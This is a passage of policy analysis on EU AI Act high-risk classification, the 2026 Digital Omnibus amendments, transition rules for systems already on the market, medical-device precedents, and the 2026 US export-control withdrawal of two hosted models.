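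Under the other route, a system has to match a specific use listed in Annex III, not just fall within one of its eight areas. The employment entries, for example, include software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, but not software that plans staff canteen menus. The match depends on the intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A system can therefore be high-risk before anyone uses it, as Mondaq's *Commission draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems* points out.

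Article 6(3) lets a provider judge that its own Annex III system is not high-risk. The system must pose no significant risk of harm, for example because it has no material influence on decisions. It must also do at least one of these things:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
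- prepare for an assessment that a person will make

A provider cannot use the exemption for a system that profiles people, that is, automatically evaluates personal characteristics such as performance at work. The product route has no such exemption.

### How the Commission can change the list

The Commission can change the uses in Annex III by delegated act. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 7* page gives two conditions for each kind of change, and both must hold.

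| Change | First condition | Second condition |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or modifying a use | It belongs to one of the eight existing areas | Its risk is at least as great as that of the systems already listed |
| Removing a use | The systems no longer pose any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights | Removal does not lower the overall level of protection under EU law |

The Commission has to consider eleven criteria when it judges the risk. They include how widely people use the system, how severe the harm could be, whether those affected can opt out, whether anyone can reverse the outcome, and how much good the system does. The Act doesn't assign weights to the criteria. It also doesn't specify whether a new use has to be as risky as a typical entry on the list or only as risky as the mildest one.

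Removing a use looks harder than adding one, because the Commission has to show that the use no longer poses a significant risk, not merely that other uses are worse. Narrowing an entry may be easier than removing it. Article 7 sets the same conditions for "modifying" as for adding, so the Commission could argue that a narrower entry only needs to cover uses that are still risky enough. The excluded uses would then leave the list without passing the test for removal. An opponent could reply that cutting part of an entry is a removal, and the text doesn't settle the point.

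The Commission cannot add a ninth area by delegated act. Only Parliament and the Council can add one, and the Commission doesn't have to review the areas until August 2028.

As with the compute threshold, Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a delegated act, extendable by another three. They can block the act but not rewrite it. If both tell the Commission early that they won't object, the act takes effect sooner. According to the amended text on the Future of Life Institute's site, the Commission holds the power to adopt these acts for five years from August 2024, and the power renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes renewal. Either can revoke the power at any time, but acts already in force stay valid.

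A reviewer will therefore usually have about three months' warning of a new entry. The Digital Omnibus, which went through the full legislative process, took a little over eight months from proposal to entry into force.

### The first annual review

Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI Act’s bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* that the European Commission's first annual review of Annex III had missed its August 2025 deadline. The Commission published the review on 20 May 2026 as *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), which proposed no change to Annex III.

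The Commission drew on three kinds of evidence. Many member states said they saw no need for a change yet. Around 20% of the 547 responses to a public consultation suggested new uses, wider entries or new areas. Commission staff reviewed 3,791 incidents recorded by the OECD's incident monitor between January 2024 and May 2025. They picked out about 30% for closer study, and a third of those, roughly 380, probably belonged to an area in Annex III.

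Many of these incidents fell within an area but did not clearly match any listed use. These often involved political disinformation. The Commission also marked several uses for monitoring, including tenant screening, debt collection, AI companions and decisions on firearms licences.

Cameras that detect traffic offences fall under law enforcement, one of the eight areas, but the Commission concluded that they pose less risk than the law enforcement uses already listed. Traffic offences are typically administrative, so the consequences for the driver are milder than in a criminal case.

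The review is weak evidence that the list is complete. The high-risk rules did not yet apply, so no authority had experience of enforcing them. The OECD monitor also collects mostly incidents that the media have covered, so it can miss cases such as a job applicant who may never find out that an algorithm wrongly rejected them. The Commission acknowledged that its incident data were incomplete and often too brief to classify, and it expects a better assessment once the rules apply.

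### What the 2026 amendment changed

The Digital Omnibus left every entry in Annex III unchanged. It affects the high-risk category mainly through a new definition, a transfer within Annex I and a shorter registration form.

The old definition of "safety component" covered components that fulfil a safety function and components whose failure endangers the health and safety of people or property. The Omnibus kept both groups but limited the first to components intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. New paragraphs in Article 6 add that a system does not qualify as a safety component if it is used only for non-safety aspects of things like convenience, performance optimisation or quality control. However, a system whose failure would endanger health and safety always qualifies.

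The definition is therefore narrower, but perhaps by less than it first appears. Take software that assigns lifts to floors to shorten waiting times and also prevents dangerous crowding in the lobby. Someone could have argued that it fulfilled a safety function under the old text, but it doesn't under the new one, because its provider intended only to save time. If a fault in the same software could open the doors between floors, it would be a safety component under both texts.

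Under another new paragraph, a product no longer meets the assessment condition if it needs a third-party assessment only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. An AI safety component in such a product is therefore not high-risk by this route.

Moving machinery to Section B of Annex I affects the duties for its AI systems more than their high-risk classification. Most of the AI Act's requirements don't apply directly to products in that section, but the Omnibus requires the Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's requirements, keep protection at a consistent level, and apply by 2 August 2028. Parliament and the Council will have two months to object, extendable by two, instead of the usual three months, extendable by three.

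If the Commission copies the AI Act's requirements closely and on time, a machine builder may have much the same work as before. If it is late, a component in a machine will be labelled high-risk, but most of the duties won't apply to it. Nobody can tell yet which will happen, so a reviewer should record the duties for machinery as undecided.

The requirements for products still in Section A could change too. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where a product law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act does, and which of the Act's requirements it can limit as a result. If it limits requirements for medical devices, for example, those devices would still be classed as high-risk but would have less to comply with under the Act.

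### A quality-control camera before and after

Suppose a factory's packaging machine has a built-in AI camera that photographs each item and rejects scratched ones. To isolate the effect of the amendment, assume the machine needs a third-party conformity assessment for health and safety reasons. The table compares this camera with a similar one that stops the machine when it detects a hand near the blades.

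| Camera | Verdict under the old text | Verdict under the amended text |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects scratched items | Probably not high-risk, but arguable | Not high-risk |
| Stops the machine when it sees a hand | High-risk, with the Act's full requirements | High-risk, with most requirements left to machinery law |

The first camera's classification was arguable because the Act did not define a safety function. A cautious provider could have classed it as high-risk only because it was part of a dangerous machine. The preamble to the Omnibus now rules out that reasoning, since being part of a regulated product does not by itself give a system a safety function. The second camera fulfils a safety function under any reading of the term.

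A camera that checks brake discs for cracks is harder to classify. Its provider may call this quality control, but a missed crack could kill a driver. The exclusion covers only non-safety aspects of quality control, and the rule about dangerous failures does not specify whose safety it means. Read literally, that rule makes the camera a safety component. A manufacturer could object that the camera is part of the inspection machine, not the car, so only the machine's risks should count. For now, it is safer to classify the camera as high-risk unless the guidelines or a court ruling excludes it.

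There may be no official record of how any of these cameras was classified before the Omnibus. The Omnibus changed the high-risk rules for products before they started to apply, so a classification from 2025 was only the provider's own forecast. The cameras would not have been in the EU database of high-risk systems either, because the duty to register covers uses in Annex III, not products. Article 6 also does not require a provider to document a decision that its camera is not a safety component, although it does require documentation from a provider that claims the exemption for an Annex III system.

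An auditor who later wants to know why a camera left the category therefore depends on the provider's files. The most useful document is a dated note that quotes the definition the provider applied and describes what would happen if the camera failed. With that description, the auditor can apply either version of the definition to the camera.

### The status of the draft guidelines

The Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026 give examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) reports that the consultation on them closed on 23 July. The compliance company Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. There was no sign of a final version by late November. Uuk (2026), in *The EU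 AI Act Newsletter #115*, covered the Commission's latest work on the Act, including a draft template for assessing effects on fundamental rights, but did not mention final guidelines.

Even the final guidelines will not be binding. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) states that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. National authorities will probably still start from the guidelines, so a provider that disagrees with them should document its reasons.

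The draft also appeared seven weeks before the Omnibus was adopted. Osborne Clarke found that the draft interpreted the condition about third-party assessment broadly, so more AI systems in regulated products would count as high-risk than businesses may have assumed. The final version will have to reflect the amended definition and the new paragraph on risks such as radio interference, both of which tend to narrow the high-risk category. A provider that used the May draft to classify a product should check the classification again.

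The Commission can update its examples at any time without the consent of Parliament or the Council. A series of small updates could cause category drift, in which the practical scope of an entry changes while its wording stays the same. A provider can make this drift visible by recording which versions of the guidelines and the Act it used.

### A CV-screening tool that claims the exemption

Suppose a company sells software that copies dates, degrees and job titles from CVs into a standard table for recruiters. The software doesn't score, rank or reject anyone. Annex III covers software for screening job applications, but the company claims the exemption for a narrow procedural task.

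The provider's verdict was "not high-risk" before the Omnibus and remains so, because the conditions for the exemption are the same. The amendment changed only what the public can find out about the verdict.

The old form for registering an exempt system in the EU database had nine items, which Statewatch's *Information to be registered in the EU database of high-risk AI systems* lists in full. The amended form has seven, listed on the European Commission's *Information to be submitted upon the registration of high-risk AI systems* page.

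| Item | Old form | Amended form |
|---|---|---|
| Provider, contact details, representative and name of the system | Yes | Yes |
| Intended purpose | Yes | Yes |
| Which condition for the exemption applies | Yes | Yes |
| Short summary of why the system is not high-risk | Yes | No |
| Whether the system is on the market, withdrawn or recalled | Yes | Yes |
| Member states where it is available | Yes | No |

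Under the old form, the entry for this tool might have explained that it only copies information and never compares candidates. Now the provider can name only the condition, "narrow procedural task". Unless the entry describes the tool's purpose in detail, people reading the database will find it hard to tell this tool from one that does far more under the same condition.

According to the preamble to the Omnibus, the shorter form is more proportionate for systems that pose no significant risk. National authorities can still ask for the provider's full assessment.

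That defence is reasonable for the authorities, but they first have to decide which assessments to request. A summary of the reasons would have helped them find the doubtful ones, and each authority could have used the list of countries to see which tools were on sale in its territory. Job applicants, journalists and researchers lose more, because they have no comparable right to see the assessment.

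There is no historical record of the two deleted items either. The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before registration was originally due to start, so no provider ever had to submit them. The only explanation for an exemption claimed before then is probably in the provider's own files.

If the provider adds a score from 0 to 100 for how well each candidate fits the job, the tool is then profiling people and loses the exemption under either version of the Act. Its status changes because the system changed, not because the rules did. Promising that a recruiter will check every score does not restore the exemption, since human involvement does not change the tool's purpose, as Mondaq explains in its summary of the draft guidelines. However, the public entry might not show the change if the provider does not update its registration.

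A tool that only removes applicants without a required licence falls between these two versions. Its rule is simple and procedural, but it decides which applicants remain under consideration. Osborne Clarke warns that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect, and the final guidelines might overturn a judgement about a tool like this.

### Designing products to stay outside a category

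High-risk duties cost money, so providers have a reason to design or market their products to avoid the category. In an example from the Commission's review, a chatbot marketed as a treatment for a mental health condition is likely to be a medical device and may be high-risk by the product route. The same chatbot marketed as a wellbeing tool would probably match no use in Annex III, unless it included emotion recognition, which would make it high-risk.

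Lawyers already treat classification partly as a question of drafting. Open Legal Blog Archive's *High risk AI system guidance published* (2026) advises providers to prepare contracts and promotional materials together so that a system is not "inadvertently categorised as high-risk". This advice is legitimate, and the Commission also wants providers to describe their systems consistently. Still, the advice shows how much a system's classification depends on documents the provider writes.

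None of this shows how common evasion is. Gasiola and colleagues based their warning about "risk hacking" on incentives, not on a count of cases. There is also no enforcement record, because the high-risk duties have not started to apply under either route.

A provider that changes its product to avoid the high-risk duties can make it safer. If it removes the scoring function from a CV tool, applicants no longer face an automated score, which is one of the risks the category exists to control. If it keeps the function and renames it "candidate insights", applicants face the same risk as before. An auditor can tell the two cases apart by checking what the software does before and after the change, rather than relying on the provider's description.

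The chatbot also complicates the notation V(s, e, r), because the company could change the verdict by rewriting its website, without changing the software or the law. It seems best to treat the intended purpose as part of the system s, since the Act classifies a system together with its purpose. An auditor should then save the provider's sales pages and instructions along with the software's version number.

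Several rules limit what a provider can achieve by relabelling. A component whose failure would endanger people is a safety component whatever its provider calls it, and an Annex III system that profiles people cannot be exempt. Under Article 80, national authorities can re-examine a system that its provider has classed as not high-risk, and can fine the provider if they find it misclassified the system to avoid the requirements.

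The draft guidelines would go further for general-purpose systems. If a provider presents an assistant as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the assistant's intended purpose. Excluding a use in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples or advertising promoted it. For instance, a company that forbids recruitment in its terms could not rely on that exclusion if its advertisement showed a recruiter ranking candidates with the assistant.

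This part of the draft may be open to challenge because the Act distinguishes the intended purpose from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", yet the draft gives weight to whether a high-risk use is foreseeable. A provider could argue that the Commission has blurred the two and made almost every general assistant high-risk. The Commission could reply that a company which advertises a product for every purpose intends all of them. Only the Court of Justice can settle this, and until it does, providers of general assistants will have to decide how much to rely on their exclusions.

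Customers can also move a system into the high-risk category. An employer that turns a general assistant that was not high-risk into a tool for ranking applicants becomes its provider under the Act and takes on the high-risk duties. The original company must normally help with information and technical access, but not if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. In that case, the employer may have to assess a model it did not build without the documentation it needs.

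## Deciding what happens to systems already in use

When a revision moves a system into a stricter category, customers may already be using thousands of copies of it. Whoever writes the revision has to decide whether the new duties apply to those copies and, if so, from what date.

### Five ways to treat an existing system

One example is tenant-screening software, which landlords use to score people who apply for a flat. It is not on the AI Act's high-risk list, but the Commission is monitoring it. If the EU added this software to the list, it could treat products already on sale in five main ways.

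Grandfathering would permanently leave tenant-screening software already in use under the old rules. The provider followed the law when it designed and priced the product, and the regulator could concentrate on new products. Tenants would bear the risk, because software that wrongly rejected people before the revision would continue to do so. Grandfathering also favours established companies, since new competitors have to pay for an assessment that existing providers avoid.

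The EU could instead grandfather the software only until it changes. A provider that is rebuilding its product has to test it anyway, so an assessment costs less at that point. Tenants still bear the risk until then, and the provider has a reason to put off improvements.

A deadline gives providers time to test, assessors time to hire staff and landlords time to find a replacement. Tenants are exposed to the risk until it passes, after which providers pay the cost. The deadline only works if the assessors and technical standards are ready in time.

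Requiring immediate compliance makes sense for duties that a provider can meet quickly, such as keeping logs or telling applicants that software scored them. For duties that take longer, it puts providers and their customers at risk. A small company might have to stop selling a harmless product because it could not finish the paperwork in time.

Withdrawal is the best choice when the harm is severe and nobody can fix the product soon, though it moves most of the risk to the people who depend on the system. A landlord can go back to reading applications, but a hospital may have no safe substitute for software it has built its emergency department around.

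### Past conduct and future use

The law mainly limits these options when a new rule applies to past conduct. Suppose the EU adds tenant screening to the list in 2030. Fining a provider for selling untested software in 2029, when the law didn't require a test, would apply the new rule to past conduct. Requiring a test before the provider sells or hosts the software again would regulate future conduct, even if the provider wrote all the code under the old rules.

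The leading American case on this distinction is *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994). A co-worker had sexually harassed Barbara Landgraf, but the trial court found that the law at the time gave her no remedy. While her appeal was pending, Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which allowed damages in such cases. The Supreme Court refused to apply the new damages to the old conduct. It asked whether a law "attaches new legal consequences to events completed before its enactment". If so, courts presume that the law does not apply to those events unless Congress clearly intended it to.

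The Court added that a law isn't retroactive merely because it upsets someone's plans. A ban on gambling, for example, harms a person who has already started building a casino, but it only regulates future gambling. *Landgraf* sets a rule for interpreting statutes, so Congress can legislate retroactively if it states that intent clearly and stays within constitutional limits, such as the ban on retroactive criminal punishment.

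EU law makes a similar distinction. A measure normally cannot take effect before its publication. The Court of Justice allowed exceptions in *Racke* (1979) only if the purpose of the measure requires it and the EU respects the legitimate expectations of those affected. New rules can generally apply to the future effects of existing situations. A company can claim a legitimate expectation if an EU institution gave it precise assurances, but not merely because it hoped the law would stay the same.

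The Commission suspended import licences for Chilean apples while a shipment was at sea. In *Sofrimport* (1990), the importer won damages because an existing regulation required the Commission to take account of goods in transit.

A provider of tenant-screening software would struggle to make a similar case, because anyone can read in the AI Act that the Commission reviews the high-risk list every year. A provider that relied on an express exemption in the Act would have a stronger argument if the EU abolished the exemption without notice, but the EU could probably still end it with reasonable notice.

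Loosening a rule doesn't excuse earlier breaches of it, although under EU criminal law an offender gets the lighter penalty if a later law sets one. A provider whose system is moved out of a risk category should therefore keep its old test records.

### The AI Act's transition rules

Article 111 of the AI Act uses several of the five options. The table combines the article's amended parts, taken from the official text of the Digital Omnibus, with its unamended parts, taken from the European Union's *Artificial intelligence act* (2024).

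| What is already on the market | Placed there before | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems with a use in Annex III | 2 December 2027 | Exempt until a significant design change |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Exempt until a significant design change |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | The same two dates | Must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case |
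| Parts of the EU's own large IT systems, such as those for borders and visas | 2 August 2027 | Must comply by 31 December 2030 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Must comply by 2 August 2027 |
| Systems that generate synthetic text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | Had to comply with the duty to mark their output by 2 December 2026 |
| Systems covered by the two new prohibitions | Any date | Prohibited since 2 December 2026 |

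The exemption for high-risk systems applies to "operators", a term that includes the businesses using a system as well as its provider. An employer with an exempt recruitment tool therefore also avoids the duties the Act places on users of high-risk systems, such as assigning trained staff to oversee them.

According to the preamble to the Omnibus, the exemption covers a "type and model", not just individual copies. If a provider lawfully sold one unit before the cut-off date, it can keep selling further units afterwards without extra certification, as long as the design stays the same. This explanation appears only in the preamble. Article 111 itself refers to systems "that have been placed on the market", so a competitor could argue that a copy sold in 2029 was not placed on the market before the cut-off date. The argument would probably fail, because courts use a preamble to interpret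 unclear wording and this one is explicit.

What counts as a significant change is less clear. According to the preamble to the original Act, the term is equivalent in substance to "substantial modification", which depends partly on whether the provider planned the change in its initial conformity assessment. An exempt system may never have had a conformity assessment under the Act, in which case there is no plan to compare the change with. The preamble also mentions changes to a system's intended purpose, while Article 111 and the Omnibus mention only changes to its design. A provider that sells an unchanged system for a new high-risk purpose therefore cannot be sure the exemption applies.

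By postponing the high-risk rules, the Omnibus also made more systems exempt. It moved the cut-off from 2 August 2026 for all high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. A system first sold between the old and new cut-offs can stay exempt indefinitely if its design doesn't change and public authorities are not among its intended users. The deadline for public authorities is still August 2030, which is now two years and eight months after the Annex III rules start, instead of four years.

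Older general-purpose models are not exempt from the Act, but their providers have until 2027 to comply. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the Omnibus left this deadline unchanged. Some providers trained their models before anyone had to keep the records the Act now requires. Under the Commission's guidelines, they don't have to retrain a model to make up for missing records, or recover information about training data at disproportionate cost, but they do have to disclose and justify the gaps.

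The new prohibitions on non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material have no exemption for older products, because Article 111 leaves the Act's prohibitions unaffected. An app that had been on sale for years had to comply on the same day as a new one. The law firm Steptoe notes that the ban also covers systems not designed for such material, if that output is reasonably foreseeable and repeatable and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A general image generator could therefore stay on the market if its provider added effective filters in time, but an app made solely to undress people in photographs could not.

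Providers had a little over four months to prepare, from 27 July, when the Omnibus took effect, to 2 December. Given how severe the harm is, that arguably favours the companies at the expense of the people in the images.

### Two CV-screening tools, two months apart

Suppose that on 15 November 2027 a company sells the first licence for a tool that ranks job applicants, and on 15 January 2028 a rival starts selling an identical one. The high-risk rules for Annex III systems start to apply between those dates. Both tools profile people, so neither provider can claim the exemption for narrow tasks.

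| Event | Tool first sold in November 2027 | Tool first sold in January 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| A private employer buys it in 2029, with the design unchanged | No high-risk duties | Full high-risk duties |
| The provider repairs a minor security flaw | Probably still exempt | Probably no new assessment |
| The provider replaces the ranking model in 2029 | Probably loses the exemption and needs a full assessment | Probably needs a new assessment |
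| The provider also intends it for public authorities | Must comply by 2 August 2030 | Full duties from the first sale |

Applicants face the same risk from both tools, although those rejected by the older one can still rely on data protection and anti-discrimination law. The rule makes the rival pay for an assessment while competing with a product that didn't need one. It also gives companies a reason to rush a first version to market in November 2027, because a single lawful sale is enough to protect later ones.

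The incentives are worst when a system turns out to be faulty. If the November provider discovered that its tool ranks women too low for engineering jobs, retraining the model could fix the fault, but might also count as a significant design change and end the exemption. The provider might then crudely adjust the scores instead, or do nothing until somebody complains. This problem would be much smaller if the EU had made clear that a provider can repair a harmful fault without losing the exemption, although providers would then be tempted to describe every upgrade as a repair.

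It may also be hard to tell whether two versions are the same type and model. Ferrario argues that the Act gives auditors no test for deciding whether two systems count as the same at a given time. In one of Ferrario's examples, a vendor offers facial recognition systems to two airports. The systems are built on the same open-source models and are equally accurate, but one is faster and costs much more. The authorities consider them the same product, while the vendor insists they are different. Under Article 111, a vendor whose older version is exempt would instead have an incentive to argue that a newer version is the same.

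The exemption will probably expire sooner for most online software than for AI built into machines, because providers update online software so often. A provider that wants to use the exemption should save a copy of the system as it stood on 2 December 2027, with its documentation and test results, so that it's possible to tell years later whether the design has changed significantly.

### Uses and models added later

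Article 111 has no specific rule for a use that the Commission adds to Annex III by delegated act. Its cut-off for Annex III is 2 December 2027, whenever the Commission adds the use. If tenant screening joined the list on 1 January 2030, a literal reading would have odd results:

- A tool first sold in 2026 would be exempt, unless its design had changed significantly since 2 December 2027. A change in 2028 would end the exemption even though tenant screening was not high-risk at the time.
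- A tool first sold in 2029 would have to comply on 1 January 2030, although its provider had no high-risk duties when it launched the product.

A court might prefer to count from the date the new entry takes effect, because the original preamble gives legal certainty and time to adapt as reasons for the exemption. The wording of Article 111 doesn't support that reading well. The Commission could avoid most of the problem by giving the new entry a later start date, for example 18 months after adoption. Whether the Commission could exempt tools already in use is less clear, since Article 7 only lets it change the list of uses.

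The rules for general-purpose models have a similar gap. If the Commission lowered the compute threshold in 2028, a model released in 2026 could become a systemic-risk model. The 2027 deadline would not help its provider, because it applies only to models released before August 2025. The provider would have two weeks to notify the Commission, and Article 111 gives it no extra time for the other duties. The provider would normally have at least three months' warning while Parliament and the Council considered the delegated act, which is enough time to write a notification but perhaps not to test a model thoroughly and improve its security.

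### What happened with medical devices

Medical device regulators have used most of these options for much longer. In 1976, the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to require approval before a device goes on sale. Types of device already on the market could stay there, even in the highest-risk class, until the FDA called for applications. Manufacturers could also sell a new device without full approval if they showed it was "substantially equivalent" to an existing one.

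Manufacturers used this comparison to sell hip implants in which a metal ball moves against a metal socket. In some patients, the implant shed metal particles that damaged the surrounding muscle and bone. DePuy, part of Johnson & Johnson, recalled its ASR hips in 2010, after about 93,000 people had received one. Data from a British registry had shown that roughly one patient in eight needed another operation within five years.

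In February 2016, the FDA gave manufacturers of metal-on-metal total hip replacements 90 days to apply for approval or stop selling them. This ended the hips' exemption from approval, the main requirement for devices in the highest-risk class, 40 years after Congress created that requirement. The change is sometimes called a reclassification, but the hips were already in that class.

The exemption lasted so long partly because it had no end date. It also spread to newer designs, because each could be compared with an older one. The AI Act's exemption is narrower, since a new product has to be the same type and model as the old one, not just equivalent to it. But it also has no end date for systems sold only to private customers, and Article 111 doesn't give the Commission a power like the FDA's to require approval for an old type.

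The EU set deadlines for medical devices to meet stricter rules but kept postponing them. A 2017 regulation let devices certified under the old rules stay on sale for a limited time. The EU postponed the start of the regulation from May 2020 to May 2021 because of the pandemic. In 2023, it moved the end of the transition period from May 2024 to December 2027 for higher-risk devices and December 2028 for most others. It did so because there were too few assessment bodies to certify every device in time, and hospitals could have lost products they needed.

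The 2023 extension was probably better for patients than a sudden shortage, but it disadvantaged manufacturers that had already paid for new certificates. The EU did attach useful conditions. To qualify, a manufacturer generally had to apply for certification by May 2024 and could not significantly change the device's design or purpose.

The AI Act's deadlines could be postponed again for similar reasons. The European Parliament's research service reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, several member states had not yet appointed the authorities that will supervise some AI systems.

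Another delay would do more lasting damage under the AI Act than under the device rules. Extending the device deadline only gave manufacturers more time to comply. If the EU postpones the high-risk rules again and Article 111 stays as it is, more AI systems will reach the market before the cut-off, and many of them may never have to comply. The EU could avoid this by postponing the duties without moving the cut-off for the exemption.

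### Withdrawing a hosted model

A recalled hip implant stays in the patient until a surgeon removes it, but a developer can switch off a hosted model within hours because the model runs on servers the developer controls. Anthropic did this with two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, in June 2026.

On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the ban applied inside and outside the United States and covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

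The government was worried about a jailbreak that might let people use Fable 5 for cyberattacks. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) traces the warning about it to a researcher at Amazon. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor, known software flaws, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

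On 26 June, the government allowed selected American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the company had added more safeguards in the meantime.

In the notation V(s, e, r), the withdrawal involved both new evidence (the reported jailbreak) and a new rule that applied to two named models. The government hadn't revised a general category, so this was not an ordinary reclassification. Both the safeguards and the rule had changed by the time the models returned, so their return doesn't show that the original versions were safe.

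The interruption lasted 19 days. By Anthropic's account, Fable 5 had reached hundreds of millions of people, though they could still use the company's other models. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the EU lost access to Mythos only days after Anthropic had offered it, following weeks of negotiations. Foreign security teams also lost the chance to use the model to find and repair flaws. The withdrawal protected people from attacks in the meantime if the government was right about the danger, but if Anthropic was right, attackers could have used another model.

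### The legal basis for the withdrawal

The government relied on export control law, not on a law about AI safety. The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, was an "is informed" letter. Such letters require a company to get a licence before exporting a particular item, and they take effect without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the Commerce Department had used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never so broadly.

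Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two provisions cited in the letter. Section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations concerns military-intelligence uses by users from specified countries, including Russia and China. The other provision, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

Neither provision fits well. The letter applied to foreign nationals of every country, not only those covered by section 744.22, and it didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models would help. It is also doubtful that letting someone use a hosted model counts as an export. The regulations treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export, but a user who types a question and reads the answer never sees the model's weights or source code. The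 Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

The government could argue that users can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing, because people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rule on releases to foreign nationals in the United States excludes finished programs. Rozenshtein considers the government's authority plausible, since some answers might be controlled technology, such as information needed to develop tools for cyberattacks. This reasoning better supports blocking dangerous answers than blocking all foreign users. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not clearly cover it.

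A company challenged the directive in court on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, which restored access but did not establish whether the directive had been lawful.

A later US framework for testing new models has done little to clarify the position for developers. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, writes that the administration has not published the framework, so it is unclear which models it covers. Developers therefore can't plan for it, and their customers can't judge how likely they are to lose a model at short notice. The Center for American Progress calls the emerging system "de facto licensing". Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process set out in law.

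### Released weights

If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run their own copy. Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the developer then loses control. The developer can stop offering the file, but can't switch off other people's copies or force anyone to install a safer version.

Only some of the five options therefore remain after publication. A new rule can require the developer to stop distributing the model, restrict companies that host it or build it into products, and ban particular uses. It can't get every copy withdrawn, so some will effectively be grandfathered whether or not the legislator wants this.

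Opponents of restrictions conclude a ban would be pointless. Tech Policy Press quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who argues that people share published weights around the world "in minutes" and that a US ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. The article compares this with the claim that gun control disarms only people who obey the law. A ban on hosting would make a dangerous model harder to find and more expensive to run, which might deter a casual user. It would do little to stop a capable group that had already saved a copy.

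Under the Digital Omnibus, a provider must take corrective measures when people get round a system's safeguards against the newly prohibited sexual images. The preamble requires only measures that are reasonable given how the provider released the system, and it mentions open-source releases. This avoids demanding the impossible, but it may also leave a provider with fewer duties to repair a system after giving up control over it.

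If a hosted model is just below a risk threshold, its developer can add protection when the threshold falls or the tests improve. The developer of an open-weight model can't add protection to copies people have already downloaded, so the model's classification matters most before release. That developer should leave a wider margin below the threshold or delay release until the test result is clearer.

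### Which systems to re-assess first

A large revision may affect more systems than a regulator or developer can re-assess at once. One simple way to set an order is to score each system from 1 to 3 on four points and multiply the scores:

Priority = S × E × C × R

S is the severity of the harm the system could cause, and E is exposure, or how many people it could affect. C is how close the system is to the new threshold or definition, and therefore how likely a re-assessment is to change the verdict on it. R is how hard it would be to stop the harm after discovering it. A hosted tool gets a 1 for R because its provider can change it immediately, while released weights get a 3.

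The table applies this to five invented systems after a revision that has widened several categories.

| System | S | E | C | R | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight biology model with 200,000 downloads, moderately below the new threshold | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 54 |
| Triage software installed in 40 hospitals, on the boundary of the new definition | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 36 |
| Hosted tool that ranks two million job applicants a year, on the boundary | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 18 |
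| Hosted chatbot with 50 million users, far below every threshold | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Camera that rejects scratched items in 20 factories, with an arguable classification | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The scores are rough judgements, and a priority of 54 doesn't mean three times as much danger as 18. It helps to check whether a small change in one score would alter the order. For example, if the biology model turned out to be far below the new threshold, its C would fall to 1 and its priority to 27, which would put the triage software first.

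The biology model need not come last just because nobody can recall it. A re-assessment could still lead hosting companies to remove it, warn laboratories that sell genetic material to screen orders more carefully, and stop the developer from publishing a stronger version. If none of these steps was available, the reviewer's time would be better spent on the hospitals.

A system that is a high priority for re-assessment doesn't necessarily have to be withdrawn in the meantime. Switching off the triage software suddenly could delay treatment for seriously ill patients. The hospitals could keep using it for a few weeks while a nurse checks every patient it rates as low priority. The job-ranking tool is easier to suspend because recruiters can read applications themselves, although an employer with 10,000 applicants may need time to arrange this.

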